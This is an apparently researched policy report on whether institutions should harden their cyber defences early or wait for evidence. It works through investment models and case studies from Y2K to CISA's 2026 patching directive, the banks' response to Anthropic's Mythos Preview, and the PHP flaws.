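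Assuming that a year settles the question overstates the value of waiting. Although an attack would prove that the threat is real, a year without one is only weak evidence that it isn't. If the threat has a 10% chance of being real, and a real threat would produce a visible attack in only 30% of years, a year without one lowers that chance to about 7%. Some threats may produce no small attack before the large one.

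### The option to defer

A real option is the opportunity, without the obligation, to make an investment later. It is worth more when the investment's payoff is more uncertain. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied this idea to security spending in a 2003 paper that proposed a "wait-and-see approach".

The value of security is hard to measure because its benefits are losses that do not happen. Firms can estimate these losses from past breaches, but the largest ones, from departing customers and legal claims, are the hardest to count, as Lawrence Gordon (2007) told a congressional subcommittee in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*. A firm that defers a purchase can collect better evidence first, and it keeps its money if the evidence is weak.

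Waiting for evidence can be worth more when the saving from protection is less certain, as an invented example shows. Suppose protection costs $1 million and is expected to save $1.2 million. If that saving is certain, the firm gains $0.2 million by buying and learns nothing by waiting. Now suppose the saving is equally likely to be $0.8 million or $1.6 million. Buying at once still gains $0.2 million on average. A firm that finds out the saving first buys only in the good case, where it gains $0.6 million, so it gains $0.3 million on average. If the two possible savings are $0.2 million and $2.2 million, finding out first gains $0.6 million on average, while buying at once still gains $0.2 million. The firm must subtract any loss it suffers during the wait, L in the earlier formula, from the gain from finding out first.

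The argument for waiting holds only if the firm cannot recover the money it spends, the same protection will still be for sale later, and waiting brings information. The argument is weak for measures that help against many threats, such as tested backups and multifactor authentication, because their value hardly depends on whether one particular threat is real.

Firms do seem to wait for evidence. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, wrote that firms tend to defer much of their security spending until a major breach. Their example was the American retailer Target, which told investors after its 2013 breach that it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million. Target had not neglected security, having spent hundreds of millions on it in the preceding years. But it could have delayed the investment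 for good reasons or because it misjudged the danger. An outsider can justify almost any delay by saying that the option to wait was valuable, unless the firm wrote down its estimates of p and L beforehand.

Lawrence Gordon did not offer the theory as a general excuse for waiting, and he told Congress that the difficulty of estimating risk was no reason to avoid estimating it. He also described spillovers, in which one firm's security protects others on its network. A firm that waits until the best time for itself has therefore probably waited too long for everyone else.

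Sharing information about attacks should make institutions' decisions about when to invest in defenses more accurate, but it will speed up only some of them. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues argued that firms which share this information will invest sooner, because it reduces the uncertainty that makes waiting valuable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission cited this argument to justify its rule on disclosing cyber incidents, according to the University of Maryland School of Public Policy. Cai and Zhao (2023), in *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity investment*, reached a different result with a later model. In their model, a firm becomes less likely to defer investing when the shared information suggests a large benefit, and more likely to defer when it suggests a small one. This seems closer to the truth, because news that attackers have lost interest in a method is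 a good reason to postpone defending against it.

### Attackers show the defender where to spend

A defender often knows that attackers will come but not how they will get in. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who faces 25 possible attacks and can pay for a separate defence against each. The attacker knows exactly what each attack would cost him, while the defender has only estimates. σ (sigma) measures how far the true costs may differ from those estimates. In each round the defender chooses which defences to pay for, and the attacker then uses the cheapest undefended attack, if it is profitable.

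Böhme and Moore compared a defender who has one chance to choose defences with one who can add more after seeing each attack. They set the asset's value at $1 million and the loss from each attack at $25,000. The table gives their results, where "Return" is the return on security investment as a percentage of what the defender spends.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chance: defences built | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
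| One chance: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| One chance: return | 51.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
| Repeated chances: defences built at the outset | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Repeated chances: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Repeated chances: return | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

With no uncertainty, both defenders build the 11 defences that make every attack unprofitable, and waiting has no benefit. At σ = 1, the defender with repeated chances starts with 9 defences instead of 12. Attacks become more frequent, but the return rises from 31.2% to 52.8% because the defender avoids paying for protection that attackers would never have tested. Some breaches therefore result from a good strategy rather than incompetence.

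At σ = 4 the results reverse, and the option to wait leads to more early protection. A defender with only one chance to act builds nothing, because the money would probably go to the wrong places. A defender who can respond later builds seven defences immediately, and builds at least one at the start in every other case too.

When British banks replaced card signatures with PINs, for example, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. But criminals moved to cash machines abroad and to purchases made without the card present, and did so faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments. Protecting every channel from the start would have cost much more, and some of the money would have been wasted.

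Böhme and Moore's case for waiting depends on small losses. In their model, each attack costs the defender 2.5% of the asset's value, and the defender survives any number of attacks. They count only the defender's own costs and accept that harm to others may call for public policy. They also found that a moderately uncertain defender should build more defences early when those defences need a large initial investment.

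The strategy also requires the defender to repair a weakness once attackers have revealed it. By that standard, American officials should have started protecting against tampered software after NotPetya in 2017, so the model is a better excuse for their uncertainty before that attack than for their inaction afterwards.

### Learning from a long series of attacks

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a defender who responds only to past attacks can do almost as well as one who studied the whole system in advance.

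The model represents a computer system as points joined by links. A point is a state of the system, such as the attacker controlling the web server, and a link is a step from one state to another. The attacker follows a path from a fixed starting point and collects a reward at each point along it, for example by stealing credit card numbers. The defender divides a fixed budget, B, among the links. Money spent on a link raises the attacker's cost of using it, but by less if the link has a large "attack surface", meaning it is hard to defend.

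In each round, the defender divides the budget among the links, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which links the attacker used. The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the system, not even of which links exist, and moves money towards the links that attackers use. It takes all past attacks into account, because spending the whole budget on the latest one would leave the other links undefended. The proactive defender knows the whole system from the start but must choose one fixed division of the budget.

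Barth and colleagues showed that the attacker's average profit per attack is higher against the reactive defender by at most

B × √(ln N / 2T) + B × (ln N + W) / T

where N is the number of links, T is the number of attacks, and W is the average of 1 divided by each link's attack surface. Both terms shrink as T grows. For a system with 100 links, each with an attack surface of 1, the limit is about 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.6% after 10,000. An attack in this system can never cost the attacker more than B, so the limit says nothing useful until about the eleventh attack. They proved a similar result for the attacker's return, meaning his gains divided by his costs.

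A reactive defender can even do better than a proactive one who has misjudged what attackers want. Suppose a system has 20 equally exposed targets and only one is valuable to attackers. A proactive defender who does not know which one has to divide the money equally, and attackers then earn 20 times the return they would against a defender who knew. A reactive defender finds the valuable target by watching where the attacks go.

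The proof assumes that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move money freely from one defence to another. The defender must also see the attacks. A reactive defender learns nothing from a long-hidden intrusion, such as the one at SolarWinds, until somebody detects it.

The comparison also favours reacting. Both defenders face the same list of attacks, so it doesn't account for attacks that stronger early protection would have discouraged. Barth and colleagues see defence mainly as a deterrent, and a company that looked easy to rob during its first hundred attacks might attract more. This objection doesn't undermine their advice to security managers, which was to invest in detecting attacks, deploy repairs faster, and avoid overreacting to the latest incident.

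### The catalogue of exploited flaws

In November 2021, CISA (2021) issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which orders US civilian federal agencies to repair software flaws by fixed dates. It applies only to flaws that attackers are known to have used, which CISA lists in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The catalogue's first version had 290 entries, 182 for flaws from 2017 to 2020 and 108 for flaws from 2021, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021).

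CISA studied records going back to 2019 and found that attackers had exploited less than 4% of all known flaws, according to its guidance on the directive, *BOD 22-01*. Severity scores are a poor substitute for evidence of exploitation. By July 2022, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had 787 entries, while 56,342 known flaws had a score of "high" or "critical", according to Bokan (2022), *Binding Operational Directive 22-01*. An agency that repaired every flaw with such a score would have had about 70 times as many to fix as one that repaired only those in the catalogue.

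The threshold formula gives a rough test of the rule. If the chance that attackers will use a flaw is 4%, waiting makes sense only when the loss from waiting is less than 24 times the cost of the repair. That is probably true for an office program on an isolated computer, but doubtful for a server on the open internet that gives an intruder control of a whole network. However, the formula considers only one flaw at a time. The best argument for the catalogue is that an agency's repair staff have limited time, so every hour they spend on a flaw that nobody exploits delays the repair of one that attackers are using.

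But of the flaws attackers do exploit, they use 42% on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. By the time a flaw enters the catalogue, therefore, attackers already have victims. Most agencies can learn from these attacks without suffering them, but the first victims are harmed. The 4% share also includes only exploitation that someone noticed, so it leaves out attacks by spies who stay hidden.

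Waiting works fairly well here because the software maker has often already published a fix, which an agency can install within days of proof that the flaw is being exploited. Even so, CISA has moved away from waiting where the danger is greatest. Its June 2026 directive puts some unexploited flaws among those to fix first, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

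### Evidence from American hospitals

Models can show that waiting is sometimes rational, but testing whether it works in practice requires data. Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied this question in American hospitals in *Proactive versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*. Hospitals suited the study because the law required them to disclose breaches and an industry body collected detailed data on their security spending.

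Kwon and Johnson followed 2,386 hospitals over five years (Johnson, 2013, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*). Their data covered 2005 to 2009, and they counted an investment as proactive if the hospital made it before a breach and as reactive if the hospital made it in response to one (Temple University, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*). They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as earlier spending raises or lowers the rate of breaches at any given time.

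Proactive investments were associated with lower breach rates than reactive ones. After including the costs of security programmes and of disclosing breaches, Kwon and Johnson concluded that proactive spending was also more cost-effective. The effect was stronger at the state level, which suggests that one hospital's spending may help its neighbours. Lawrence Gordon had described this spillover, and a hospital has little reason to consider this benefit to others when deciding when to spend.

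The association in the study may have another explanation. Hospitals that spend before a breach may have better managers, who would also train staff properly and keep track of laptops. Many of those that spend after a breach may have been breached because they were easier targets. A model can adjust for some of these differences but rarely for the quality of management.

If the association is causal, it still fits Böhme and Moore's results better than it first appears. Hospitals resemble one another and can read about each other's breaches, so they face little uncertainty about the likely attacks. In the model, a defender with little uncertainty builds nearly all its defenses at the start. Also, under the study's definition, a hospital that bought encryption after a breach at a nearby hospital would apparently count as "proactive", though it had waited for evidence. The study is therefore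 strong evidence against waiting for one's own breach, but weaker evidence against waiting for someone else's.

### When the defence takes years to build

The threshold formula so far assumes that protection takes effect on the day the institution pays for it, but most large measures take longer. Suppose the work takes two years, and the institution can start now or a year from now.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
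|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | Exposed | Exposed | Protected | Protected |
| Wait a year | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Protected |

The institution is exposed in the first two years whatever it chooses. The choice affects only year 3. In general, if hardening takes T years, a year's wait costs the loss in year T + 1, and that is the L to put in the formula:

p < I / (I + L in year T + 1)

If the yearly loss is constant, build time doesn't affect the threshold. With a cost of $10 million and a yearly loss of $40 million, the threshold is 20% whether the work takes a week or five years. Build time matters when the loss is growing, as it usually does when a capability is spreading to more attackers. Suppose the loss triples every year, from $40 million in year 1 to $120 million in year 2 and $360 million in year 3. For a defence that takes two years to build, the threshold is then 10/370,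 or about 2.7%.

The decision should be based on the damage two years ahead, which nobody has seen yet, and by that figure work should start now on a threat with a 10% chance of being real. An official who used this year's damage of $40 million would get a threshold of 20% and wrongly decide to wait. Looking two years ahead can also favour delay. If software makers are likely to remove a weakness themselves, so that the loss in year 3 would be only $5 million, the threshold rises to about 67%.

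### When waiting fails

Waiting is a bad choice when the first loss would be catastrophic because, as Barth and colleagues acknowledge, there would be no next round in which to use the lesson. An institution can learn from an attack on somebody else, as federal agencies do from the catalogue, but only if that attack leaves the other targets unharmed, as ransomware at one pipeline company does. An engineered pathogen that spread between countries would hurt most of the institutions that might have learned from it.

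Waiting for evidence works less well when defences take a long time to build, even if each loss is bearable, because attacks can continue during the work. The two models that most favour reacting assume that the defender can act on a lesson before many more attacks arrive. A security team can shift its effort from firewalls to databases within days, but a pipeline company cannot separate its business network from its control network in the week after an attack. Nor can anyone quickly turn money already spent on one large system into another.

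When an attack capability spreads quickly, defenders have less time to act on a lesson. Suppose AI hacking tools become freely available four to seven months after the closed model's release. An institution that waits a year after that release for proof, then takes six months to build its defence, is exposed for 11 to 14 months after the tools become freely available. The proof may well be an attack on the institution itself during that time.

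Even then, an institution doesn't have to choose between paying for everything now and doing nothing. Much of the early work on a large project is cheap, such as surveying old systems, designing the replacement and drafting the rule, and the institution can stop if the threat proves unreal. Starting now then risks only the first year's spending, F, and the condition for waiting becomes

p < F / (F + L)

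In the two-year example, if the first year's work costs $1 million of the total $10 million, the threshold falls from 2.7% to about 0.3%. Delaying planning is therefore much harder to justify than delaying construction.

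## Have institutions hardened before the damage came?

Institutions sometimes harden earlier than the American government did with SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. Programmers fixed most of the important software before the Y2K bug could cause failures in 2000, and governments are now replacing encryption that no publicly known computer can break. In 2026, within weeks of a warning from an AI company, American banks and federal agencies began to change how they fix software.

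### The year 2000 date fault

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 looked the same as 1900. A program that calculated someone's age or the interest on a loan could produce nonsense. Bob Bemer, an American programmer, published warnings about this in the 1970s. The Social Security Administration, which has to calculate dates many years ahead, recognised the problem in 1989, but most organisations started much later. President Clinton set up a council to oversee the federal effort in February 1998, less than two years before 2000. Agencies had 92% of essential federal systems ready by the government's deadline at the end of March 1999. The Commerce Department estimated that repairs cost the country about $100 billion.

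Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the money spent on Y2K repairs was well spent. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of it was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done far less had few failures. He thought it would have been cheaper to wait and repair most systems only if they broke. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on old custom-written software and often used imported products that the makers had already repaired. Some of the errors that slipped through were also serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages, so more than 150 pregnant women were wrongly told they had a low risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

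Both sides are probably right about different systems. Waiting was sensible when a wrong date on an internal report would cost less than the repair. It was not sensible for a bank's payment system, partly because thousands of organisations would have needed the same few programmers in the same week.

The case is only partly encouraging as a precedent, because there was no attacker who could change plans, everyone knew the deadline, and any organisation that doubted the problem could check by setting the clock forward on a test machine.

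### Quantum-resistant encryption

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a method by which a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. No publicly known machine can do this even today. The National Security Agency announced in 2015 that it planned to move to encryption that resists quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology asked cryptographers for designs in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's paper.

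Some of that wait was useful. In 2022 researchers broke two of the designs that had survived several rounds of NIST's competition, one of them in about an hour on a single processor core. An institution that had adopted either design early would have had to pay for a second replacement.

The case for hurrying is that spies can record encrypted messages now and read them when a suitable machine exists. The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca put this as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for S years, replacing the encryption takes H years, and a code-breaking machine is Z years away, then secrets will leak if

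S + H > Z

Suppose a hospital takes ten years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay private for twenty. It has to start now unless it is confident that nobody will have a machine that can break its current encryption within thirty years. It would also get no warning of an attack, because it cannot tell when someone has stored a copy of its encrypted records.

Officials have set deadlines without knowing when the threat will arrive. A 2022 presidential memorandum aimed to remove as much of the risk as possible by 2035, and NIST's 2024 draft plan would discourage the most common older methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. The NSA requires most new equipment for national-security systems to support the new methods from 1 January 2027. The council of federal security chiefs only recently set up a working group to coordinate the move, according to ExecutiveGov's *Acting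 Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026). Because nobody knows Z, it is unclear whether these steps are early or late.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the company's own tests, the model had found thousands of flaws in every major operating system and browser that the software makers did not know about, according to The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but first let a small group of companies, including Apple and the bank JPMorgan Chase, use it to test their own defences under a programme called Project Glasswing.

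Glasswing was an attempt to create an adaptation buffer by giving some defenders the tool before attackers had an equivalent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought companies had six to twelve months to repair tens of thousands of flaws before rival developers, some of them in China, had similar models.

That April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. The chief executives of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo attended. The meeting took place within 23 days of the announcement. Bessent and Powell acted on a demonstration of the model's capability, without waiting for someone to use it to attack a bank.

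*Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, Bloomberg, 2026) reports that JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were among the banks that then formed special teams to work with Mythos. Many dealt directly with intelligence agencies to identify threats, according to people familiar with the work, and brought in their software and security suppliers. Some executives were alarmed at first, but after several weeks of testing they had a long list of repairs to make. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said in May that he thought hundreds of people at the bank were working on it full time.

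Staff counts measure effort. The number of flaws the banks have closed, and how quickly, would be better evidence of hardening, but banks have good reason to keep those figures from attackers. The change may also be temporary, since hundreds of people could finish working through one long list without changing how a bank routinely repairs its software.

By 20 May the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had paused some of their cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems. Regulators and banks were also still testing the new models, and the OCC was trying out Mythos. Examinations presumably also take up time that security staff would otherwise spend on repairs.

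Regulators put off some of their independent checks just when there was new reason to doubt the banks' defences. Noonan and colleagues' sources said that examiners were still discussing cyber risks with the banks and that the delay did not mean less oversight. A delay of a few months seems reasonable, but a year would be harder to defend.

The arrangement also favoured large institutions. Small banks benefit when their software vendors release patches, but they have to find the flaws in their own programs without Mythos, and they were not included in the Treasury meeting.

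### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as an order to harden federal infrastructure against risks from AI and to work with private companies on AI security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists national-security systems, the Department of War's systems and those of civilian agencies as the ones agencies must defend as a priority. The order gave the committee in charge of national-security systems 30 days to act.

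Telling agencies to make defence a priority does not harden anything by itself, as the years after the 2021 order on cybersecurity showed. CISA issued the practical instructions for civilian agencies eight days after the president's order. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that officials had described the instructions beforehand as one of the order's first results. CISA could hardly have written them in eight days. It had already discussed the new deadlines with a few agencies, and it had the legal power to issue the instructions before the order.

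### CISA's directive of 10 June

CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, on 10 June. CISA's stated reason was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on systems that have not installed it. The directive replaced the 2021 directive that created the catalogue of exploited flaws, but CISA kept the catalogue.

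Agencies now have to answer four questions about each flaw. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a law firm's briefing, sets them out:

- Can people outside the agency reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attacker have partial or total control of the system?

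The answers determine the deadline, which ranges from three to 60 days. Agencies can leave the least dangerous flaws until a system's next scheduled major upgrade. Deadlines can also change if circumstances change, so an agency that disconnects a system from the internet may gain more time to repair it.

A flaw that meets all four conditions in the worst way belongs to the three-day group. The agency must also carry out "forensic triage", a check for signs that an intruder got in before the repair. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* explains that installing a repair generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. CISA's guidance recommends that an agency work out within two hours of a listing whether it is affected, collect evidence and install critical repairs within a day, and finish a report within three days.

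Press accounts disagree about which flaws agencies must fix within three days. Federal News Network reported that meeting any three of the conditions is enough, while CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* gave all four as its example. The difference matters for recognition lag because a flaw enters the catalogue only after attackers have tried to use it. If a flaw must be in the catalogue, even the fastest response begins after that point. If any three conditions are enough, an agency could have three days to close a dangerous, exposed flaw that no attacker has tried to use.

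CISA argued that the directive would not create more work overall. Chris Butera, its acting head of cybersecurity, said that at one large agency only 1% of flaws would fall into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. One agency's figures cannot settle this, because an agency with many public websites would have a larger share of urgent flaws than one that keeps most of its systems internal.

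The directive concentrates on systems at the edge of a network. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026), CISA said that attackers who are already inside mostly rely on stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which call for other measures. Meeting every deadline in the new directive would not have stopped the login with a valid password at Colonial Pipeline or the tampered SolarWinds update.

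The directive does not bind contractors unless their contracts require it, but it did speed up one set of rules for them. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, had proposed similar rules in August 2025 and run a trial from February to May 2026. It had planned to make them compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the compulsory date forward to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. It will revoke the approval of any service that does not comply by then. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, since the new urgency brought the deadlines forward by six to ten months, but the drafting had begun well before Mythos.

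| Event | Date | Days after Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| Treasury and Federal Reserve warn bank chiefs | April 2026 | 23 at most |
| Bloomberg reports the pause in examinations | 20 May 2026 | 43 |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | 56 |
| CISA's directive | 10 June 2026 | 64 |
| Agencies must have updated their policies | 7 August 2026 | 122 |
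| Agencies must start meeting the repair deadlines | 7 December 2026 | 244 |
| Grace period ends for cloud services | 7 March 2027 | 334 |

CISA issued its directive 64 days after the announcement, without a disaster to prompt it. That was slightly faster than TSA's order to harden pipelines after the Colonial attack. But the directive gave agencies another 180 days to comply. If open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview in four to seven months, as AISI found they had with earlier models, the buffer would run out between early August and early November. The federal deadline falls after that, though within the six to twelve months that Amodei gave.

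### Three days on paper, 43 in practice

Organisations were repairing flaws much more slowly than the new deadlines required. According to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which CISA's officials cited, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose to 43 days, about fourteen times as long as the directive's shortest deadline.

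The 43-day median probably understates how long repairs take. If organisations finished only about a quarter of the repairs, the median presumably leaves out those still open. But Verizon's figures cover many kinds of organisations, most of which had no duty to follow CISA's deadlines, so they don't show how federal agencies perform. Federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks before the directive.

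The patching workload is also growing. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), by a writer who works with one patch company's catalogue, put reported flaws 114% above the 2025 total with almost a month of 2026 left. Exploits were up 70%, while patches in that catalogue were up only 22%. One patch can fix dozens of flaws, so these numbers do not prove that software makers are falling behind, but they make it less likely that agencies will find it easy to patch in days instead of weeks.

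Whether agencies met the 7 December deadline is not yet public. CISA must report the government's progress each year to the homeland security secretary, OMB's director and the national cyber director. In Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, lawyers at Wiley called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". They pointed out that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no fix, and that an agency may struggle to find out whether an attack can be automated. Tenable, which sells tools for finding exposed systems, also saw a significant gap between what the directive requires and what organisations that scan only periodically can do. Tenable profits from that opinion, but the opinion fits Verizon's figures.

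### The first test

In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, fixed two flaws that could let an intruder take over a web server without a password. Agencies faced a three-day deadline before December. UA.News' *CISA confirms exploitation of two critical PHP vulnerabilities*, which relays a TechCrunch report, traces the flaws back two years. When they first came to light, the organisation that maintains PHP saw no practical way to exploit them and did not fix them. Earlier in 2026, specialists at the company Calif found a practical way with the help of an AI model.

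The maintainers' decision may have been sensible at the time, since they had few resources and an attack seemed unlikely. But their estimate depended on how much skill and patience an attack required, and AI changed that. Other software teams have lists of flaws they set aside for the same reason, and their estimates of the chance of an attack may now be out of date too.

On 21 October, the day the repairs came out, the NSA and CISA urged everyone to install them immediately or, if they could not, to take the affected systems offline. CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*, but the NSA expected attackers to do so. On 26 October CISA added the flaws to its catalogue and gave civilian agencies until 29 October, eight days after the repairs came out, to repair the flaws and look for intruders.

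CISA set the deadline when there was little evidence of harm. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reported that the security company CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attempts by 23 October. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, noted that CISA's rules count an attempted attack as "active exploitation", so a flaw can enter the catalogue, and agencies can be required to fix it, before any attack has succeeded. Greig also reported that it was unclear how many federal systems use PHP. An agency that doesn't know where it runs PHP cannot repair it, whether the deadline is three days or thirty.

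### When a repair causes the outage

On 17 November, 27 days after the NSA's warning, the agency's internal network for classified information went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to the PHP repairs, after which some systems did not restart as expected. The NSA described a temporary problem during routine maintenance and said its essential work continued. CBS News confirmed Clayton's account with several sources in *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

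Other large failures happened in the same week, but the evidence doesn't support blaming them all on hurried repairs. Air traffic across the country stopped for four and a half hours because maintenance work had overloaded old routers. Microsoft traced its email outage to a fault in a July update, and JPMorgan blamed a software bug. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions another newspaper's claim that Wall Street executives had told members of Congress that repairs had overwhelmed their systems, but Reuters could not verify it. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that nobody had fully explained anything.

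Even one confirmed case is a reason for care, because it means hardening can do damage that the earlier formula left out. A repair that an agency installs without testing can shut down a system, just as an attack can. Friedman's worry about badly timed intervention does apply to software repairs when they are hasty, although it seemed not to. But testing takes time, and a three-day deadline leaves little. An agency can test a repair and meet the deadline only if it already has a spare system to try the repair on and a practised way of undoing it.

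### Was the danger overstated?

Some facts favour the sceptics. Anthropic itself counted the flaws Mythos had found and chose when to announce them, and a reputation for dangerous power helps to sell a model. Judging by the Frontier Model Forum's figures, Mythos was close to the existing trend on a programming test. Finding a flaw also does not mean that attackers will use it. Of the 1,093 flaws that Microsoft reported in November, attackers were already using only one. Experts played down the risk of mass attacks in the days after the PHP alarm, and two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, retracted their claims to have seen successful ones.

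Against this, people outside Anthropic checked the claim, including AISI, whose tests also showed an unusually large jump in hacking ability. The banks ran the model on their own systems and found work for hundreds of staff, which they probably wouldn't have paid for just to support a supplier's claim. Several experts had also found ways to exploit the PHP flaws by 25 October, so the sceptics were more clearly right about that week than about the danger.

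The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the defence worked or that there was little threat, because attackers cannot use a flaw that defenders have already repaired. People still argue about the year 2000 bug for the same reason, although economists could at least compare the countries that did little about it with those that did more. The equivalent today would be to compare organisations that left PHP unrepaired with similar ones that installed the repairs. If intruders broke into far more of the unrepaired organisations, the alarm was justified, but if few of those organisations came to harm, much of the hurry was unnecessary.

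An increase in reported incidents does not establish whether institutions hardened before the damage came. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, against 48 in the last two weeks of May. But the October period includes the PHP alarm, when many companies searched their systems more closely than usual and may have found intrusions they would otherwise have missed.

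### What the quick responses had in common

| Case | Fixed date | Proof an institution could see for itself | Someone able to act | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 | 1 January 2000 | Yes, by changing the clock on a test machine | Each organisation, for its own systems | Started late, but agencies had most essential federal systems ready nine months early |
| Quantum computers | None for the threat | No, since no suitable machine exists | NIST for standards; millions of users for the rest | 30 years to the first standards; replacement unfinished |
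| Banks and Mythos Preview | None, only Amodei's estimate | Yes, for banks that had the model | Bank chiefs and their regulators | Hundreds of staff at one bank within weeks |
| Federal repair deadlines | 7 December 2026 | Partly, through CISA's data on exploited flaws | CISA, with an existing power | Directive after 64 days; compliance unknown |
| PHP | 29 October 2026, for agencies | Only after Calif's work in 2026 | PHP's maintainers, then CISA | Two years of inaction, then a federal order within days of the repair |

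Proof seems to have mattered most where institutions could test it on their own systems. A bank manager can dismiss a general warning that hackers are getting better, but a list of flaws in the bank's own programs is much harder to ignore. The 2007 experiment in which researchers destroyed a generator was also convincing, but it took place in a laboratory, and pipeline operators could still believe their own equipment was different.

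Proof that an attack works isn't enough, since somebody must also have the power to act and a reason to use it. Bank chiefs had the power, and they had a reason because a bank pays for much of the damage when thieves break in. TSA had power over pipelines for almost fourteen years but no deadline for using it. The move to quantum-resistant encryption had neither a visible proof nor a natural deadline, and the invented deadlines of 2030 and 2035 substitute for a natural one.

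A fixed date can also make people start late. Most organisations ignored the year 2000 fault until the date was close, and an agency that has 180 days to comply may well use all of them. Deadlines were most useful where somebody checked progress along the way, as OMB did with its March 1999 deadline.

These five cases were chosen with their outcomes in view, and two are unfinished, so they can suggest what speeds up hardening but cannot prove it. Banks also have more money and more experienced security staff than most institutions, so they might have responded quickly to any serious warning.

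### Can a developer's announcement serve as the alarm?

Anthropic's announcement was an effective warning in 2026, but some earlier warnings from developers came to little. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, its text-generating model, because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped build GPT-2, so officials who remembered it had a reason to discount what he said about Mythos.

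They did not need to trust him much, because the first steps were cheap. Suppose that forming a team and testing a bank's most exposed systems costs $5 million, and that ignoring a real threat for a year would cost the bank $500 million. By the formula for cheap early work, the bank should wait only if the chance that the alarm is real is below 5/505, or about 1%. A developer that was right one time in twenty would still be worth listening to. But before taking expensive steps, such as replacing a core payment system, a bank would want independent evidence like that from AISI's test and its own trials.

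Silence from developers is a bigger worry than false alarms. A developer may give no warning because it hasn't tested its model for hacking ability, wants to sell the model widely, or doesn't realise what skilled users can do with it. The PHP alarm started with a security company, not a developer's announcement. The company applied an AI model to flaws other people had already dismissed.

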